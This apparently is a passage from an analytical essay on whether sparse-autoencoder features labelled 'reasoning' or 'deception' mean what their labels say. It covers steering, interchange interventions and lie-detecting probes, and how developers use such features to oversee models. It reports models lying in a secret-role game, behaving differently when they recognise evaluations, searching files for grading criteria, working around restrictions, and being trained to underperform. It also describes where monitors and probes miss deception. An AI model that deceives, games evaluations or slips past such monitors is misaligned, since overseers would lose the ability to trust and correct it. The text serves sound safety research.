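In each of the study's 22 combinations, between 45% and 90% of the latents responded at least slightly to the inserted words. The method favors a positive result, because it tries several ways of inserting the words and counts only each latent's strongest response. Even so, a large effect from a few words is hard to reconcile with the label "reasoning".

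Ma and colleagues then examined 248 of the latents on which the inserted words had a negligible effect. They used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to guess what each latent responds to, write text that fitted the guess but contained no reasoning, and paraphrase the solutions that had activated the latent. Text without reasoning counted against the latent if it produced more than half of the highest activation on the original solutions. A paraphrase counted against it if it activated the latent at less than 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 latents passed as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to planning phrases such as "Let's break down", or to formal ones such as "We are given".

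The count of zero does not measure how often these latents are wrong. The search ran for up to ten rounds and could stop once it had three counterexamples of each kind, and even a latent that is right on 90% of such passages would produce three errors in about 30 attempts. It would help to know how many latents for plainer concepts, such as colours, survive the same search. Ma and colleagues also limit their conclusion to single latents, since reasoning could be spread over many.

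They give a reason to expect this spread. Suppose solutions share one cue, such as the word "wait", that moves the activation by 1 along a single direction. The reasoning also moves the activation by about 1, but across 100 directions that vary with the problem and the phrasing, so a typical movement along each is 0.1. As in the earlier calculation for weak features, the sparsity penalty subtracts $\lambda/2$ from every strength and sets any strength below $\lambda/2$ to zero. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the cue keeps a strength of 0.8, while only about 1% of the reasoning's squared length survives. A better dictionary would not fix the problem, because the calculation already assumes one with exactly the right directions.

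A latent that researchers find by comparing lies with honest text could easily respond to words such as "secretly" instead of deception. A quick first check would be to insert "secretly" into a cake recipe and see whether the latent activates.

### Removing, adding and swapping

There are three common ways to change a feature. Let $\mathbf{h}$ be an activation, $\mathbf{d}$ a unit vector in the feature's direction, and $f$ the feature's strength.

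- *Ablation* removes the feature's contribution, which gives $\mathbf{h} - f\mathbf{d}$. If the output changes in the expected way, the network was relying on the feature. If nothing changes, the network may have a backup, because disabling one part of a language model can activate another that does the same job.
- *Steering* adds the direction, which gives $\mathbf{h} + s\mathbf{d}$. The researcher chooses $s$, often as a multiple of the feature's highest natural strength.
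- An *interchange intervention*, also called activation patching, copies the feature's value from one input to another. If $\mathbf{h}_b$ is the activation on the base input and $\mathbf{h}_s$ the activation on the source input, the result is $\mathbf{h}_b + \big(\mathbf{d}\cdot(\mathbf{h}_s-\mathbf{h}_b)\big)\mathbf{d}$. The feature therefore takes a value that the network has actually produced.

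### From steering to meaning

In the most vivid demonstrations, researchers steer a model by strengthening a latent, and the output changes to match the latent's label. Inferring from this that the label is correct requires several premises.

1. Adding the direction produces the concept in the output.
2. Adding other directions of the same length does not.
3. The steered activation is one the network could reach by itself.
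4. The network normally affects its output through this direction in the same way.
5. A direction that produces the concept in the output is also active when the concept is present in the input.
6. Therefore the direction stands for the concept.

The phrase "produces the concept" is ambiguous. A model steered with a "deception" latent might write a story about a liar, or it might lie to the user. Only lying to the user would count as deception by the model, but a judge who looks for the theme of deception in the output would accept both.

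Comparing an edit with edits along other directions matters because some edits may succeed even when the feature is not well learned. The causal editing scores of dictionaries with parts frozen at random values suggest this.

Steering can also push a network well outside its usual range. Ma and colleagues added three "reasoning" latents, one at a time, at twice their highest natural strength. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options each, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. Two of these scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that steering partly disrupted the model's ability to answer at all. Those two scores would therefore be poor evidence for or against the latents being involved in reasoning.

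A feature that makes a model produce a concept also may not detect that concept. The neuron that pushes a model towards the word "John" is active on two unrelated kinds of text. Similarly, Ma and colleagues point out that strengthening a latent for the word "wait" could make a model write "wait" more often, and perhaps produce longer solutions, even if the latent doesn't represent reflection. Steering doesn't test whether a latent detects deception, which an overseer would need it to do to use it as an alarm.

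The premise about normal operation is the most disputed, because a direction can change the output exactly as expected even if the network doesn't ordinarily use that direction.

### A pathway that opens only under intervention

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network of three hidden units. For an input $x$, the units take the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is

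$$y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x .$$

Only the third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, so it is disconnected. The second would affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant.

The direction $\mathbf{d} = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ lies halfway between the first two units. Copying its value from the input 5 to the input 1 changes the hidden units from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. This is exactly the output for the input 5, although the direction does not include the unit that carries the signal. The value along $\mathbf{d}$ differs between the inputs because the disconnected unit does, and copying it adds part of that unit's difference to the dormant unit.

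Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John then gives something to someone, the model correctly predicts "Mary". It relies partly on which name came first, and earlier work had found that one layer of neurons, the MLP in layer 8, contributes little to tracking name order. The researchers searched for a name-order direction in both this MLP and the residual stream. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that an interchange along it changes the output as intended.

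The table gives the average shift in the model's preference towards the other name. At 100%, the model is indifferent on average.

| What the researchers copied | Shift towards the other name | Cases where the model chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
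| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Most of the effect of the MLP direction depended on a component that cannot influence the output by itself. Removing the corresponding component from the residual-stream direction made little difference, and other checks linked this direction to the parts of the network known to handle name order. Makelov and colleagues therefore treat the residual-stream direction as a success for the method. They also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction with a stronger effect than the one in the trained MLP.

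Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about how networks distribute information. They also show that the test for the illusion can wrongly rule out a good direction. In the three-unit network, the third unit carries the whole signal. But the output depends on the second and third units together, so the third unit's direction includes a component that has no effect on the output. Without that component, copying from an input of 5 to an input of 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, a loss of 80% of the effect.

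Wu and colleagues also question the size of the effect in GPT-2. The shift was 46.7%, but the model changed its answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues respond to this kind of objection by noting that several parts of a network often contribute to one answer, so three components with effects of this size could together change it. In a further experiment, on recalling facts, each direction was trained on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction need only return the answer from the source input and would probably not generalise.

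The reply's objection to the test that removes the disconnected part is sound, since a good direction can fail that test. The reply does less to explain why copying the whole MLP activation had an effect of −8%, meaning that the difference the network itself produces in that layer does not move the answer towards the other name. The layer could contain two real signals that cancel, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge, but the success with random weights makes this less likely. The distinction matters to an overseer, whatever it is called, because a direction of this kind could control a model's answers while revealing little about how the model normally reaches them.

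### When a part does more than the whole

Copying the whole activation is a useful reference because it involves no training. Tanyel and Ayvaz use it in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) to explain why learned directions often have a larger effect than the activation that contains them.

Let $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ be the difference between the two activations, and let $\mathbf{w}$ describe how quickly the output rises along each direction. For small changes, copying the value along $\mathbf{d}$ has the effect

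$$e(\mathbf{d}) = (\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d})(\mathbf{d}\cdot\boldsymbol{\Delta}) .$$

The effects of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to $\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\Delta}$, the effect of the whole. One direction can have a larger effect than the whole only if the combined effect of the others is negative. If $\mathbf{w}$ and $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ both have length 1 and the angle between them is $\theta$, the effect of the whole is $\cos\theta$. The most effective single direction lies halfway between them and has the effect $(1+\cos\theta)/2$.

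| Angle | Whole activation | Most effective direction | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

When the angle is 90 degrees, the difference between the inputs doesn't affect the output, yet one direction appears to account for half of the largest possible effect. As in the MLP, that direction combines a disconnected direction with a dormant one.

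A method that rewards larger effects will tend to find such directions. On CausalGym, a benchmark for locating linguistic features, the median score of DAS was two to three times that of copying the whole activation. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of copying the whole activation instead of maximising its own effect. They also examined 4,630 places in six models where copying the whole activation had no clear effect. DAS had a significant effect at 4,300 of them, mostly because the intervention made later parts of the network attend more to the altered position.

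They recommend reporting the effect of changing a learned direction next to the effect of changing the whole activation at the same place. If the first effect is larger, they recommend not counting the excess as evidence about the network. This comparison only considers the size of the effects, so the misleading direction in the three-unit network would pass, because it has exactly the same effect as the whole activation.

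SAE training does not reward effects on the output, so an SAE latent is less likely to have this problem than a DAS direction. But an overseer who tries thousands of latents and keeps the one with the strongest steering effect is again selecting for effects on the output.

### Interventions that link networks and brains

Neuroscientists have long intervened on brains, for example by stimulating motion-sensitive neurons in monkeys, but their comparisons of brains with artificial networks have relied mostly on correlation. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) note that researchers rarely test claims of similarity causally. They compared 47 vision models with fMRI recordings of ten people watching short videos. For most brain areas, several quite different models matched the recordings about as well as the best one.

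Grujičić and Illari, in *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics*, discuss two studies that went further. In 2019 Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used a network to design images for particular neurons in the monkey visual area V4. Some images drove a neuron beyond its highest response to natural pictures, and others were meant to activate one recorded site while keeping the rest quiet. The success of these images is good evidence that the network predicts V4 responses outside the data used to fit it. But the experiment did not examine what the neurons contributed to recognising objects, and responses above the natural range may not reflect how the neurons normally work.

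Sexton and Love (2022) in effect performed an interchange intervention between a brain and a network. They used a linear map to translate brain responses into the format of one network layer, replaced that layer's activations with the translation, and checked whether the network still classified the pictures correctly. This tests whether the brain data contain the information the rest of the network needs, not just whether they correlate with the network's activations. Responses from every visual area they tested, including early ones, worked best when substituted into the network's later layers.

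That result conflicts with the usual finding, which Bashivan and colleagues relied on, that early brain areas match early network layers and later areas match later ones. The interventions therefore did not settle which layers correspond to which areas. Both studies used a fitted linear map, and Grujičić and Illari conclude that the studies improved prediction and control but did not yet explain how the brain recognises objects.

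### Comparing decisions instead of geometries

Another way to focus on what matters for a task is to compare the decisions that can be decoded from two systems. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) do this for pairs of categories such as cars and chairs. For each system, they find the axis that best separates the two categories. An image's position on that axis is its decision variable, which reflects how clearly the system's activity marks it as a car. They then correlate the two systems' decision variables within each category, so that the correlation isn't high merely because both systems can tell cars from chairs.

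For example, suppose three cars have values of 3, 2 and 1 in one system and 1, 2 and 3 in the other, and every chair has a negative value in both. Both systems classify every car and chair correctly, but the correlation between their values for the cars is −1, because the clearest car in one system is the least clear in the other.

To correct for noise, the researchers split each system's units in half. They then divide the typical correlation between halves of different systems by the typical correlation between halves of the same system. If these correlations are 0.32 and 0.64, the corrected value is 0.5.

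The correlation between two monkeys was 0.57, while the average correlation between the monkeys and 43 networks trained on ImageNet was 0.29. Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to match the monkeys less well (correlation −0.70). Training on larger datasets did not close the gap. Training on deliberately misleading images made networks more similar to one another but not to the monkeys.

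The method ignores differences that are irrelevant to the task, but it doesn't show that either system uses the axis, because the monkeys were only looking at the pictures and the researchers chose the readout. It is still a useful template for testing a latent's label. An overseer could correlate the latent's activation with people's ratings of how deceptive each text is, separately for lies and for honest texts. A latent for betrayal might separate lies from honest texts quite well but rank the lies differently from how people do.

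### A combined test for one latent

An overseer could combine these experiments to test the latent labelled "deception", using the false test report. The overseer should choose the latent or group of latents, its threshold and the number of texts in advance, so that the experiments measure an error rate instead of letting the overseer search for successes or failures.

1. *Minimal pairs.* Write two transcripts in which a coding assistant says "All tests passed". In one, the log the assistant has just read shows that they did. In the other, it shows two failures. The report itself is identical, so a latent that responds only to its wording cannot tell the two apart. The latent should be active on the report only in the second transcript. If it is right on 60 pairs out of 60, the overseer can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 5% of such pairs.
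2. *Paraphrases.* Reword both reports, make them longer and shorter, and translate them. Remove words such as "secretly" from texts that contain lies, and add them to honest ones. The activation should follow the mismatch between the log and the report.
3. *Nearest confounds.* Add a general who openly changes sides, which is betrayal without a lie. Add an assistant that saw only the first half of the log and wrongly believes that all the tests passed, which is a false statement without deception. Add a spy novel, where the correct answer depends on whether the alarm should respond to descriptions of lying. Report the errors separately for each kind of text.
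4. *An intervention with side effects.* Copy the latent's value from the honest transcript into the deceptive one, then ask the model whether the assistant was honest. The answer should move towards "yes". The model should still say that two tests failed, because otherwise the intervention has changed its reading of the log. Ask unrelated questions too, and repeat everything with random directions that move the activation by the same distance, and with the whole activation from the honest transcript.

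The experiments may give conflicting results. A latent that is right on the first three kinds of text but has no effect in the fourth could still serve as an alarm, because an alarm only has to detect deception. The overseer would have less reason to trust it on new kinds of input, though, because the model might recognise deception there in some other way. A latent that changes the model's answer but is inactive on the false report may be useful for steering, but it would not set off the alarm.

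## Features that overseers rely on in safety work

Developers already use labelled features to help judge whether a model is safe to release. The published cases differ in which checks the researchers made and how much the safety judgement depended on the labels.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report published with the model in 2025, describes an attempt to measure this recognition from the model's activations. The researchers trained an SAE on a middle layer and compared the final model with an earlier snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They ran both on honeypots, invented scenarios that tempt a model into misconduct, and on similar scenarios. Features labelled "fake or suspicious content",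 "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "Rationalism and AI safety" were more active in the final model than in the snapshot.

None of these labels mentions tests, so concluding that the model recognised evaluations requires assuming that it treats a scenario that looks fake as a test. The features that rose most also included one for colons after JSON field names. On scenarios about financial crime, the largest increase was in a feature a person had labelled "Sexual/NSFW roleplay". Perhaps that feature responds to invented scenarios in general, in which case its label is too narrow.

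Anthropic then checked whether the features affect behaviour by steering against 14 directions, one at a time. Ten were SAE features, and four came from pairs of prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and another introducing a real scenario.

| Steering | Misaligned actions on 100 honeypots | Responses that mention a test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Over 80% |
| Against one of the 14 directions | 0 to 5 for most, 8–9 at most | Significantly fewer |
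| Along one of ten random SAE features | 0 | Somewhat fewer |

The comparison with random features makes it unlikely that just any strong disturbance would have produced the misconduct. But ten features are a small sample. If a quarter of all features had such an effect, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 6% of the time. A stricter comparison would use features that are active on the same honeypots but unrelated to fiction or tests.

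The "fake or suspicious content" feature makes words such as "fraud" more likely, and some honeypots involve fraud, so steering against it could have made the model less sensitive to wrongdoing rather than less aware of the test. Anthropic acknowledges that the directions might combine evaluation awareness with alignment, but considers this less likely because neither the prompt pairs nor the features' examples seem to concern ethics. The direction from the fictional and real prompts also increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, which supports Anthropic's reading. In one transcript with the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, the model used data marked "DO NOT USE" while writing that this violated the policy, so it could still identify the violation.

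These experiments are mainly evidence about the features' role, which varied between scenarios. Steering led to a few misaligned actions in tests of research sabotage but none in tests of financial crime. The features' natural activations were less informative. In 1,000 responses from the earlier snapshot, they only weakly predicted misalignment among those that didn't mention a test.

In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026), Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations seem to largely distinguish evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. This does not by itself show that the model represents evaluations as tests, because invented scenarios and real conversations also differ in style.

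### Lies that left the "deception" features inactive

The Sonnet 4.5 card also reports that no features related to deception or secrecy stood out among those that changed during training. Anthropic counts this as limited evidence against strategic deception but calls the experiments "far from airtight". The inference requires "deception" features to have good recall, because a feature that misses actual deception would also fail to stand out.

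In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested recall on other models. They wrote a transcript of a game in which the model secretly leads one faction and wins if the other players elect it president. The players demand to know its faction. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them. All 38 models they tested lied at least once.

The researchers then examined automatically labelled latents in Gemma. Those for "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and two kinds of falsehood were inactive during most of the lies. Only one, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, they changed the strength of more than 100 features related to deception, concealment and identity, but the model generally kept lying. By contrast, adjusting a banana feature could stop the model from mentioning bananas. Suppressing three features at once did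 sometimes stop the lying, but the model's answers became barely coherent. Strengthening a feature labelled "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie where it otherwise hadn't.

For these lies, the labels predicted neither the features' activity nor their role. However, the study was small, and the prompt told the model to play ruthlessly to win. A lie in a game may also be closer to a bluff in poker than to a false report to a user. An overseer might accept an alarm that does not go off for bluffs, but would need to know about this limitation.

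A second experiment used 149 prompts about insider trading. The overall pattern of SAE activations separated responses in which the model made the trade from refusals, without using any labels. But the features that differed most had descriptions such as "Trade execution code patterns". These features may reflect only that some responses contained trades, so the separation is little evidence that the activations reveal deception.

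*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) reports a more positive result for Qwen 3-4b. A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input. The researchers identified 112 deception features by hand, and steering down the ten most frequent made every deceptive response honest. Steering them up made 21% of honest responses deceptive, but it also made 50% of deceptive ones honest. If these features simply controlled deception, strengthening them should not have made any responses honest, so some of the success of steering down may also come from disrupting the model.

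### Features that select transcripts for review

Feature labels don't need to be as accurate if people read what the features flag. Anthropic used features this way while training Claude Mythos Preview, according to its system card (April 2026). An automated pipeline found SAE features for a list of concepts, including deception and unsafe behaviour, by comparing texts with and without each concept. The researchers regularly sampled transcripts from training and flagged those in which a feature's highest activation reached the 99th percentile of a reference set.

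With this threshold, each feature flags about 1% of transcripts like those in the reference set. If 20 features varied independently, about 18% of those transcripts would get at least one flag, so the flags need sorting. Another model grouped the flagged transcripts, and the researchers discarded groups in which the model under study was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. The features evidently respond to descriptions of misconduct as well as to actual misconduct. People then read the most worrying groups.

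A "strategic manipulation" feature flagged one transcript in which the model had searched the file system for information about how its task would be graded, and eventually found the criteria. The transcript is useful to the developers even if "strategic manipulation" is a poor description of the feature. In another case, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, while a feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. The label matters more here, because Anthropic was concerned that training would teach the model to ignore a restriction even when it internally represents doing so as morally wrong. If the feature responds to awkward workarounds in general, that concern has less support.

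In steering experiments, features related to transgressive actions sometimes made such actions more likely and sometimes less likely, apparently because these features can also make the model more cautious. An overseer who suppressed these features to prevent misconduct might therefore increase it in some situations.

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic concludes from interpretability analyses that the model is "aware" that some of its reckless actions are transgressive. An active feature for rule-breaking is evidence that the network distinguishes these actions from permitted ones. "Aware" suggests more, such as that the same information would affect the model's answer if someone asked whether the action was allowed.

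### Deception features and claims of consciousness

Researchers have also used features labelled "deception" as evidence about whether models are honest when they deny being conscious. In the first experiment of *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) told chatbots to focus on their own focusing. The models then usually described subjective experiences, which most of them denied having under other prompts.

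In the second experiment, the researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B the same instruction and asked, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" They steered it with features whose labels mention deception or roleplay, using two to four at a time in the main comparison. They also tested the steered model on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Measure | Features suppressed | Features amplified |
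|---|---|---|
| Share of answers affirming consciousness (50 trials each) | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Average truthfulness on TruthfulQA | 0.44 | 0.20 |

Strengthening the roleplay features produced fewer claims of experience, whereas one would expect more if the model were only playing a conscious character. Berg and colleagues suggest that the denials may be the roleplay, and that the features may track honesty in general. They do not conclude that the models are conscious. They also considered whether suppressing the features merely weakens trained restrictions. The same steering had little effect on violent, sexual or political content, and did not produce claims of experience under the other prompts.

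However, the TruthfulQA result is weak evidence about honesty, because a wrong answer on that benchmark can simply repeat a popular mistake. The two averages also don't show whether suppression made the model more truthful or amplification damaged its answers. Steering with random features at the same strength would help distinguish these explanations.

Another label concerns hiding an artificial nature to maintain a roleplay. If that label described the feature's role, amplifying the feature should make the model less willing to identify itself as an AI without experiences. Instead, amplifying it led the model to deny having experiences. DeLeeuw and colleagues also tested a feature with one of the same labels, "tactical deception and misdirection methods", in the same model. Turning it all the way down or up did not stop the model from lying in the game. If the feature controlled honesty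 in general, it should have had some effect.

In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) used classifiers to test whether a model's answers about its own sentience match what it represents as true. They trained the classifiers on activations from questions with known answers, under instructions that sometimes forced the model to answer wrongly, so that the classifiers could learn to distinguish the answer given from the one represented as true. For Qwen3-32b, a self-referential prompt raised the average probability of a "yes" to questions about its own sentience from 0.05 to 0.31, but the classifier's estimate of the probability that the true answer was "yes" fell from 0.11 to 0.05. On this evidence, the denials were sincere. Kaiser and Enderby suggest that steering the deception features may change what the model represents as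 true, rather than stop it from lying.

The researchers' classifiers need validation too. When they instructed the model always to answer "yes", one type of classifier's estimate for the model's sentience rose from about 0.15 to 0.79. They therefore relied on another type, which was more stable and also passed a test in which the model denied having dangerous knowledge. But they assumed in both the training questions and the test that the model had this knowledge, so a classifier that had only learned to associate such topics with "yes" would also have passed.

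*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) offers a third reading, in which post-training suppresses reports about internal states and steering partly removes this suppression. It compares the result with the finding that models report changes to their activations more often when a refusal direction is removed. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which studies that direction's effect, warns that such methods could also produce more convincing but unfaithful reports.

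All of these readings can explain why suppressing the features leads to more claims of consciousness. Nobody knows whether the model is conscious, so researchers can't use the claims to check the labels. Tests on subjects where researchers know what the model represents as true would be more informative.

### What lie-detecting probes detect

A false statement can be a mistake, a lie or a line in a play. A falsehood detector should respond to all three, but a lie detector should respond only to the lie. Deception is different from both falsehood and lying, because someone can mislead by choosing which truths to tell. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines eight earlier probes and finds that some of those presented as deception probes were in effect trained to detect lies. It tests the probes on a persona that states falsehoods, and it reports failures on role-play. A user who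 asks for such a persona is not deceived by it, so a deception probe should not flag its statements.

Researchers train many deception probes by telling a model to be honest in one prompt and deceptive in another, then fitting a classifier to the difference in activations. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in how well such probes worked. They conclude that these probes capture deceptive intent rather than particular content. Some probes may also partly track whether the model was instructed to deceive, a signal that would be absent when it lies unprompted. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) addresses this by training probes on each kind of deception and testing them on the other. It also reports that success at detecting deception and success at controlling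 it do not always go together.

A single probe may not be enough to detect every type of deception. Natarajan and colleagues improved the AUC by 0.032 with the best universal probe and by 0.108 when they matched probes to types of deception. They chose the matches after seeing the results, which biases the second figure upward. However, their experiments on synthetic data suggested that similar gains are possible when the type is known in advance. They advise organisations to define the threats they care about and choose probes to match.

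*Telling FIBS* (2026) provides the best evidence for generalisation. Its probes were trained only on falsehoods about the context, but they also detected falsehoods about a model's own beliefs and goals. On politically motivated falsehoods, the AUC was at least 98% for all but the smallest model. The paper also tested models deliberately given hidden goals or habits.

| Test | AUC | Recall with 2% false alarms |
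|---|---|---|
| False denials of a hidden goal, "enterprise tier" | 99.7% | 94% |
| Denials of the model's own goal, "free tier" | 75% | 2% |
| Model trained to underperform in mathematics | 63% | – |

In the second row, recall equals the false-alarm rate, so at that threshold the probe was no better than flagging statements at random. Either the probe missed lies or the model did not represent those denials as false. Either way, an overseer who had seen only the first row would have expected the probe to work.

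### Whether a useful feature needs the right label

One response to these cases is that labels need not be exact, because developers can use a feature that predicts and changes behaviour whatever it means. Peng and colleagues make a related argument that SAEs are more useful for discovering concepts that researchers could not have specified in advance than for detecting known ones. In one evaluation they cite, which covered 113 classification tasks, classifiers trained on SAE latents did not outperform classifiers trained directly on the model's activations. This is understandable, because the latents are computed from the activations and cannot contain more information about the concept.

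Discovery also tolerates errors better, because once an SAE has suggested a concept, researchers can look for it directly in the data without the latent. Peng and colleagues note that this step can catch an unreliable feature, whereas unreliability directly harms detection and steering. In the Mythos Preview pipeline, people provide the same safeguard by reading the flagged transcripts. In an early example of discovery from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Claude falsely claimed to have forgotten something at a user's request, and the researchers noticed a latent for internal conflicts or dilemmas. They would have missed it if they had monitored only latents labelled "deception".

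The opposing view is that high-stakes uses depend on how features behave in cases that nobody has tested. Someone who believes that a barometer measures storms can still use it to predict them. But if they carry it up a mountain, the reading will fall in good weather too, and only someone who knows that it measures air pressure will expect this. Overseers similarly need accurate labels, because they use them to predict what features will do in new conditions.

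I think each position is right about a different use. A feature that helps people find misconduct is valuable even if its label is imprecise, provided that someone checks what it finds. But when an overseer treats an inactive feature as reassurance, nobody reads the transcripts it missed, so recall errors can go unnoticed. An overseer who uses a "deception" latent as an alarm relies on it in both ways, reviewing conversations that trigger it and leaving the rest unread.

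### Before the "deception" latent becomes an alarm

The overseer would need to know the following about the latent in the earlier example.

| What the overseer needs to know | What remains possible without it |
|---|---|
| Whether it responds to the assistant's own lies | It responds to stories about liars and misses false test reports |
| Whether it responds to lies that nobody requested | It tracks instructions to deceive, or the setting of a game |
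| Its recall for fabrications, omissions and half-truths separately | A good average conceals one kind that it always misses |
| Which other latents respond to deception | A narrower latent is active in its place on the most important cases |
| How often it exceeds the threshold in ordinary use | Reviewers receive too many false alarms to read them carefully |
| Whether a keyword search or a simple probe does as well | It adds nothing to a search for words such as "lied" |
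| What happens to the model's judgements when the latent changes | It accompanies deception in the tests, but the network recognises lies by another route |
| Whether these results hold for the current version of the model | Further training has changed what activates it |

Before comparing snapshots of Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic confirmed that the SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable. This is a sensible test of the dictionary, but a latent could start responding to different passages without changing either measure much.

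Evidence about lies that nobody requested is probably the hardest to obtain. Researchers can produce thousands of instructed lies, but an overseer may have only a few confirmed cases of the assistant deceiving a user unprompted. If there are three such cases and the latent is active on all of them, its recall on unprompted lies could still be as low as 37% at the usual 95% confidence level.
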